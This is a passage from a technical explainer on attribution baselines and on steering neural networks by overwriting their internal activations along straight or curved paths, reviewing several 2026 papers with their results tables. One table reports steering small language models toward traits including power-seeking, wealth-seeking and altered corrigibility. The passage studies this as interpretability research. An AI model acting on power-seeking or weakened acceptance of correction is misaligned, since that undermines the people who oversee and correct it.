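The baseline is often a blank input rather than a real case like the anchor. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline that has a score near zero and no signal of its own, and recommend a black image for image networks and a vector of zeros for text. They admit that the zero vector is not a valid text. For a loan application, all zeros would describe an applicant aged zero with no income, requesting a loan of zero over zero months. The model's prediction for such an input is an extrapolation, and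 every feature's share depends on it.

On a straight line, a feature with the same value at both ends gets a share of zero. Sarpong and Commey show this with x₁x₂ at the anchor (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives the two features shares of 1/2 and 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives them 0 and 1. Both results are correct because they compare the anchor with different baselines. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, and dark ones get little unless their derivatives are very large. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, found that Integrated Gradients missed the dark hull of a boat for this reason. A white baseline would hide white objects in the same way. Kapishnikov and colleagues averaged the shares from a black and a white baseline, which raised the straight line's score on the ImageNet photographs from 0.655 to 0.667 but lowered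 it on the retinas from 0.833 to 0.824.

Another remedy, used by a method called GradientSHAP, is to draw many baselines from the data and average the shares. The shares then add up to the difference between the anchor's prediction and the average prediction for the baselines. In the example, with (0, 0) and (1, 0) as equally likely baselines, the shares are 1/4 and 3/4. Both ends of every line are now real cases, though the lines can still cross regions without data. A bank can also choose which group to draw baselines from, such as all past applicants or only those it accepted. Comparing a rejected applicant with each group explains different things, so the bank should tell the applicant which group it used.

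Choi and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each image. They first change the network's weights slightly so that it becomes less confident about the image. Then they search for a slightly altered version of the image to which the original network responds as the changed network does to the unaltered image, and they use this altered version as the baseline.

Choi and colleagues checked whether confidence rises steadily from the baseline to the image, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if confidence never falls. Across six networks, the correlation averaged between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for Integrated Gradients. The higher averages are partly by design, because the method searches for a nearby image with low confidence to use as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against baselines that differ from a real image by a carefully chosen change too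 small to see, because the shares may then reflect that change. Choi and colleagues report that their baselines remove the features the network relies on.

### One number per feature

Even with a well-chosen baseline and curve, the shares leave out most of the response plot. For the earlier function f = x₁² + x₂, the shares from (0, 3) to (1, 2) are 1 and −1, which do not show that f dips on the way. They would not show where a loan score crosses the bank's threshold either. The low rank correlations for Integrated Gradients suggest that predictions often rise and fall along its lines.

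The shares also do not show interactions between features, which Sundararajan and colleagues say they did not address. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the models x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both give each feature a share of 1/2. Their responses along the line are t² and t, so a plot would distinguish them. A share is also not necessarily the effect of changing one feature alone. In the first model, returning x₁ from 1 to 0 with x₂ held at 1 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, although the share of x₁ is only 1/2.

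Plotting the shares as they accumulate along the curve preserves more of this information. In the example with the dip, the running shares are u² for the first feature and −u for the second, where u runs from 0 at the start of the curve to 1 at the end. Adding them to the starting value of 3 gives the response. The plot shows that the prediction falls at first because the loss from lowering x₂ grows faster than the gain from raising x₁, and recovers once the gain grows faster.

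## Curves through a neural network's internal activations

A neural network computes its prediction in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The possible lists at one layer form a space, often called a feature space. Someone who can overwrite the activations can draw a curve through this space and plot the network's output along it. Several papers from 2026 do this with language models and image generators, mainly to steer them, which means changing their output without changing the prompt. The papers differ on how much a curved path improves on a straight one.

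Let h(x) be a layer's activations for the input x, and let F be the part of the network after that layer, so that f(x) = F(h(x)). The response along a curve π in activation space is then

r(t) = F(π(t))

This is the earlier definition with F in place of f. In a language model, F also depends on the rest of the prompt. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own activations at every layer, and later layers combine activations from different tokens. Overwriting the last token's activations therefore leaves other information about the prompt in place.

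### Seven weekdays on a loop

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They combined seven starting days with seven increments to make 49 questions, seven for each correct answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run all the questions and record the last token's activations at layer 28, a few layers before the output.
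2. Average the activations of the questions that share an answer. This gives seven group averages. Reduce them to 64 principal components and fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes through all seven and closes on itself.
3. Choose two days, and place 50 points between their averages along the curve and another 50 along a straight line.
4. Run a question, overwrite the last token's activations with one of these points, let the remaining layers run, and read the probabilities of the seven days and of all other tokens together. Repeat this for every point and for 16 randomly chosen questions.

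The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week, so a straight line between two of them cuts across the inside. Suppose they were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from every day. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

Along the curve, the network's output probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The same happened with months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated tokens had a higher combined probability than any single answer.

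### Measuring the distance from normal outputs

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the average output probabilities for each answer when nobody interferes with the network. The distance of an output p from this curve is the smallest value of

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

over all points q on the curve. It is zero when p lies on the curve. They added up the distances at the 50 points.

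They also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 output distributions along the curve of normal outputs, and a program searched for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line. The search did not use the fitted activation curve. R² measures how closely the resulting path follows that curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, fitted curve | R², straight line | R², path found from outputs |
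|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The fitted curves reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average, and every difference in the table has p < 0.001. But the distances for weekdays are small. A distance of 0.93 over 50 points is 0.019 per point. If the normal output were certain of one day, an output that gave that day a probability of 96% would be 0.019 away. For the fitted curve, that probability would be about 99%.

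The reverse test is the more surprising result, because the search had no information about the shape of the activation curve. But for months, letters and ages, though not for weekdays, the program also penalised paths whose distance from the origin did not change evenly from one end to the other. If both ends are equally far from the origin, a straight line between them passes closer to it, so this penalty alone could have pushed the path outwards.

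In a third result, distances between items along the activation curve correlate at 0.999 with distances along the output curve, for both letters and ages. This result is weaker than it looks because both curves pass through the same items in the same order. If the items are fairly evenly spaced on each curve, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of steps between two items, whatever the shapes of the curves.

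Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives up a hill. When they moved the activations along a fitted curve, the car climbed smoothly in the decoded pictures. Moving them along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars, then a jump to the final position. The pictures are good evidence, but the accompanying probabilities of each position are not. The researchers calculated those probabilities from the distance between the activations and points on the fitted curve, so leaving the curve was bound to distort them.

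### The same comparison in one subspace

In the language-model comparison, the straight and curved paths differed in more than shape. The straight path replaced all the activations of the last token, whereas the curved path replaced only their 64 principal components and kept the rest of the question's original activations. Keeping the rest may partly explain the curved path's advantage.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the four tasks with both paths confined to the same 64 components. The curve's advantage almost disappeared, and the straight line was slightly better for months and ages. The distances below can't be compared with those in the previous table because the model and the questions differed.

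| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, fitted curve | Probability of the target at the end, both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.049 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.128 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.060 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.138 |

This is a weak test of the two paths because neither had much effect on the output, as the last column shows. On the weekday task, a weekday was the most probable token at only 4% to 5% of the points. If the output barely responds to the intervention, two paths will score alike even if one is much better. Oozeer and colleagues used the version of the model trained to follow instructions, with 21 phrasings of each weekday question. It is unclear why a method that had worked on the original model did so little here. Settling the matter would require repeating the original experiment and replacing the same components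 on both paths.

Oozeer and colleagues also propose a third path. They train a small network to map activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs, then look for the shortest path under those distances. At the end of this path, the target day was the most probable token for 76% of the pairs, compared with 29% for the other two paths. The third path stayed much closer than the others to normal outputs for weekdays (0.0085) and months, but was the worst of the three for letters and ages.

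The third path again replaced the whole activation. All three methods target the same group average at the end, so the stronger effect there must come from how much of the activation they replace, not from the route. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and say that a straight line through the full activation space still needs to be tested. Until that is done, the good weekday score is not evidence that the path needed to be curved.

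### Moving a mean without widening the spread

A path through the activations can lead to the right answer but also change something else. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts are lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution, so one can read the model's inferred mean and spread from them.

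The researchers recorded last-layer activations for lists with means of 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, and tried to make the model predict as if the mean were 500. Moving the activations in a straight line, halfway from the first group's average to the second's, shifted the predictions but made them much too spread out. When the activations instead followed a spline through the averages for means between 300 and 700, the spread stayed close to 100. The paper shows this in plots and gives no effect size in its main text.

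The widening is not mathematically necessary. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the log-probability of a number y is −(y − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Averaging this over m = 300 and m = 700 gives −(y − 500)²/(2s²) plus another constant, which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. If the log-probabilities were a linear function of the activations, up to a constant, the straight line would have moved the mean without changing the spread. The real network rescales the activations first, and its predictions are not exact normal curves, so the outcome has to be measured.

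The model also makes wide predictions without any intervention. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A wider spread is reasonable after conflicting evidence, so it does not by itself show that the activations are abnormal. The straight move is still a poor way to change the mean alone, because it also widens the spread.

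### How much curvature it takes

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly by changing the radius of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. They placed two artificial groups of points on patches of the sphere and moved points from one group towards the other. On nearly flat spheres, with a radius above 5, straight and curved moves did about equally well. Below a radius of about 1.25, straight moves took the points far off the surface. Below a radius of 1, curved moves stayed about three times closer to the surface than straight ones.

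The curved method uses a variant of principal components that also includes products of two or three activations. A straight step in these components is a curved step in activation space. Converting the result back to activation space loses part of the original activation, so the method records this part and adds it back.

Raval and colleagues tested both kinds of move on two small language models. For the first four traits in the table, the numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. For the other four, they are increases in a score out of 100 that another language model gave to free-form answers.

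| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
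| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

The curved move had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons and the straight move in five, with one tie. In some of those five, the straight move's effect was much larger, especially for rudeness in the Llama model. The move with the larger effect can also differ between models for the same trait, so curvature does not depend on the trait alone.

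Raval and colleagues suggest predicting which method will do better by checking whether the curved method makes larger changes to activations that are farther from the matching example with the trait. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between distance and size of change was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three traits where the curve clearly won, and between −0.42 and 0.14 for the other five. The pattern is promising, but it is based on eight traits, and they noticed it after seeing the results.

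### From straight to curly hair

One can ask an image generator for wavy hair, which is halfway between straight and curly, whereas no question has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used such intermediate prompts to observe the middle of the path as well as its ends. They gave the text-to-image model FLUX.1 five prompts, for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and started each image from the same random noise. They did the same for other ordered attributes, such as age and facial expression.

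The intermediate activations did not lie on the line between the extremes. Most intermediate attributes scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0 means the move from the first attribute to the intermediate one points along this line and 1 means it is at right angles to the line.

Their method gives each activation x a position z on a curve γ, and steers by adding the difference between two points of the curve:

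x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where α is the size of the step. If γ is a straight line with direction w, the difference is α·w for every x, which is ordinary straight steering. Otherwise the direction depends on how curly the hair already is.

They compared the curve with a straight line on two versions of the model, and ran one of those versions with two settings for the number of generation steps. Direction agreement uses a separate network that compares images with text to measure whether the image changes in the same way as the wording. Image distance measures how far the steered images, as a group, are from images generated from direct prompts, so lower is better.

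| Model | Direction agreement, straight | Direction agreement, curved | Image distance, straight | Image distance, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

With steering along the line, the hair stayed straight for a while and then suddenly curled. For human age, where the attributes lie close to a line, steering along the line still reached the target, although the curve did better in the middle of the range. Butt and colleagues also fitted the curve and the line to only the first three attributes and extended them to the last two. The image distance rose to 61.7 for the curve and 89.1 for the line.

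The curve is still a rough description of what happens inside the network. On FLUX.1-schnell with one step, it left 47% of the variation in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

### What is at the anchors and between them

In input space, the anchor is one real case, and the plot's height there must equal the model's prediction for that case. This check isn't possible with the group averages in the weekday task, because an average of seven questions' activations need not match any of the seven. Raval and colleagues and Butt and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a displacement to the activations of the case at hand. At a step of zero, the activations are unchanged, so the curve has a real anchor, although its shape comes from other cases.

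Between the anchors, a curve through activation space may pass through values that no input produces. The spline between Monday and Tuesday follows a rule for drawing smooth curves, and there is no data in the gap to test it. The curve of normal outputs has the same gaps, so the measured distance from normal depends partly on how the researchers filled them in. The published weekday transitions are also averages over 16 questions, so they may hide abrupt switches.

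Overwriting activations can test whether later layers use a structure found in the activations, which a plot over inputs cannot do. Recorded activations may show the weekdays forming a loop at layer 28 even if the later layers make no use of it. If changing the position on the loop changes the answer in the expected order, the later layers do respond to that position. The test covers only those layers. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the network would already have computed the day, which means their experiment gives little information about how it does the counting.

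### Choosing the groups

Before fitting the spline, the researcher also has to sort the questions by answer and decide whether the curve should close, as for months, or stay open, as for ages. Oozeer and colleagues object that this limits the method to concepts whose structure is already known. Their own method doesn't need a label for each question, but it still needs a list of the possible answers.

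The curve can depend on how the questions are grouped. When Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the weekday questions by increment size as well as by answer in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, they found a stack of loops instead of one, and the model was less certain of the day on the loops for larger increments. A single loop averages over these differences. The researchers also note that the outputs in all their language tasks name the concept directly, so it is untested whether the approach works for concepts like flattery or refusal, which can be expressed in many different words.

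Finding a straight direction requires only two groups and a subtraction. Raval and colleagues, by contrast, generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations for their datasets, and they warn that their method may slow text generation. Before fitting a curve, an inspector can record activations for a few intermediate groups, as Butt and colleagues did, and check how far their averages lie from the straight line between the averages of the two extreme groups. If the intermediate averages fall on that line in the expected order, a spline through them follows the same line, so the simpler method works just as well.
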